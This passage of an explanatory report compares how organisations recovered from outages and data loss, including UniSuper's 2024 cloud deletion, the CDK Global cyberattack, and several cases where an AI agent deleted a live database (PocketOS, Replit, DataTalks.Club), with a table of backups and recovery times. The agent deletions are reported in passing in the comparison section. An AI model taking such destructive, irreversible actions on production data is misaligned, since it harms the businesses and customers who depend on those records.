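The daily notices in UniSuper (2024) begin on 2 May. Members could log in again on 9 May, and the last services came back on 15 May. Recovery took that long because the two companies had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications, whereas Railway had one database to restore. After an outside audit, UniSuper (2025) reported that no member data had been lost. This claim is stronger than the joint statement's "minimised data loss", but both could be true if staff re-entered any data missing from the backups.

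UniSuper paid pensions as usual during the outage, but members could not see their accounts or make requests online. It accepted written requests to move money between investments and backdated them as if its systems had been working. It also asked members not to send a withdrawal request twice, because it might pay both. A rental business that entered the same booking in two databases would have had a similar problem.

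On 6 May UniSuper told members that it planned to reopen with balances from 29 April, but it was eventually able to show current ones. The plan was the closest any of these companies came to PocketOS's interim restoration. It was a much safer use of old data, because members would know what was missing from a dated balance, while a clerk using PocketOS's restored data had to decide whether to hand over a car.

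### A broken system and missing records

CDK Global supplies about 15,000 car dealerships in North America with the systems they use for sales, repairs, stock and accounts. In June 2024, it shut those systems down after two cyberattacks, which Transport Topics' *CDK* attributes to a hacking group called BlackSuit. CDK took nearly two weeks to bring "substantially all" dealers back online.

Fortune (2024) reported that many dealers went back to writing up orders by hand, and quoted one in Illinois who said that older staff "remember how to do it before the computers". A general manager told Fortune that his shop could still send applications to lenders but could not get titles, the documents that prove who owns a car. AutoNation, one of the largest dealer groups, kept its stores open throughout. It had most of its systems back in July, but some connections that automate ordering, scheduling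 and payments were still down or limited, according to SecurityWeek.

No dealer is reported to have permanently lost its past records. During an outage, a clerk cannot look up a record whether it is unreachable or deleted, but once the system returns, the clerk can use any record that was only unreachable.

The backlog after a data loss grows with the age of the backup, while the backlog after an ordinary outage grows with the length of the outage. Suppose the rental business that takes 12 bookings a day loses its system for two days but keeps its records. It writes about 24 new bookings on paper and types them in afterwards. If the system instead returns with three months of records missing, the business has 1,080 bookings to rebuild, and in the meantime the screen shows booked cars as free.

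Paper forms also work better at a dealership than at a rental counter. A car buyer can supply most of what the salesperson needs to start the paperwork, but a customer collecting a rental expects the clerk to know what they agreed last month, which isn't on a blank form. Dealers would have had the same trouble with customers who had booked a repair.

PocketOS's customers experienced both an outage and a loss of records in one weekend. After the full recovery, they had to re-enter only what had happened since Friday, as they would have after an ordinary outage.

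An outage can be expensive even when no records are lost. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that dealers lost $1.02 billion, or roughly $68,000 per dealership, according to CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers. Some of that was probably delayed rather than lost, since a buyer who gives up in June may come back in July. Lost rentals are harder to recover, because a renter who needs a car on Saturday will not come back for it on Monday. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for PocketOS's customers.

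### PocketOS beside the other cases

| Case | Copy that brought the data back | Who controlled it | Time to find it | Recovery time | Permanently lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, interim restoration | Three-month-old backup | Very probably PocketOS | Unknown | Under about 30 hours | Three months of records missing until the full recovery |
| PocketOS, full recovery | Probably a disaster backup | Railway | Unknown, but the support ticket lapsed for over 24 hours | About two days | None known; recovery point unpublished |
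| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Snapshot hidden from the customer | AWS | About 90 minutes | About 23 hours | None known; possibly up to 21 hours of homework |
| Replit, 2025 | Checkpoint | Replit, but the customer could restore it | About a day at most | About a day | None known |
| GitLab, 2017 | Snapshot made for staging | GitLab | Not stated, but apparently short | About 18 hours | About six hours of records |
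| UniSuper, 2024 | Backups at Google and at another provider | UniSuper | Not stated | One week for logins, two for all services | None, according to UniSuper |
| CDK Global, 2024 | Not stated | CDK | Not stated | Nearly two weeks | No dealer records reported lost |

In all three cases where an agent deleted data, the data was restored from a copy the provider held. Lemkin could restore his data himself. Crane and Grigorev had to persuade a support team to look for a copy, and neither could have known beforehand that one existed. GitLab and UniSuper used their own backups, so they did not need a provider to agree to search for one.

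AWS found its snapshot in about 90 minutes and then needed most of a day to restore it, while Railway took two days to start a restoration that needed about 30 minutes. Assuming the deletion happened at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, PocketOS would have had its data back at about 3 p.m. that day if Railway had found its copy as quickly as AWS did. If the whole recovery had taken as long as AWS's, PocketOS would have had the data by noon on Saturday.

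Grigorev had also paid for a fast reply. AWS found the snapshot the same night, long before his account appeared in his newsletter, so publicity can't explain its help. Railway may have acted only because Crane's post had spread widely, but the DataTalks.Club case makes it more plausible that an ordinary support request could have been enough if somebody had read it.

Of these companies, only PocketOS put months-old data into live use. GitLab and DataTalks.Club stayed offline until their better copies were ready, and DataTalks.Club's students could wait a day to see their homework. Crane had renters arriving at counters, and Railway had not told him whether a better copy existed, so using the old backup was a sensible choice. If Railway had confirmed on Friday evening that a better copy existed, he might have preferred to wait.

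These cases don't show how often agents delete databases or how often the owners recover their data. They are known because the people involved had large audiences, or because the company was big enough that its customers noticed. A developer who quickly restores a backup rarely writes about it, and a small firm that loses everything may close without explaining why. antjanlaban, who deleted the wrong Railway volume eleven days before PocketOS's agent did, attracted no press, and the public threads don't show whether the data was recovered. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of agents that have access to live databases and do no damage, which nobody has counted.

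Catalogues of incidents don't solve this, because they collect cases from the same press reports. They can also mislead readers about outcomes. The OECD's entries for PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Replit all describe a loss of data, although the owners recovered all three databases.
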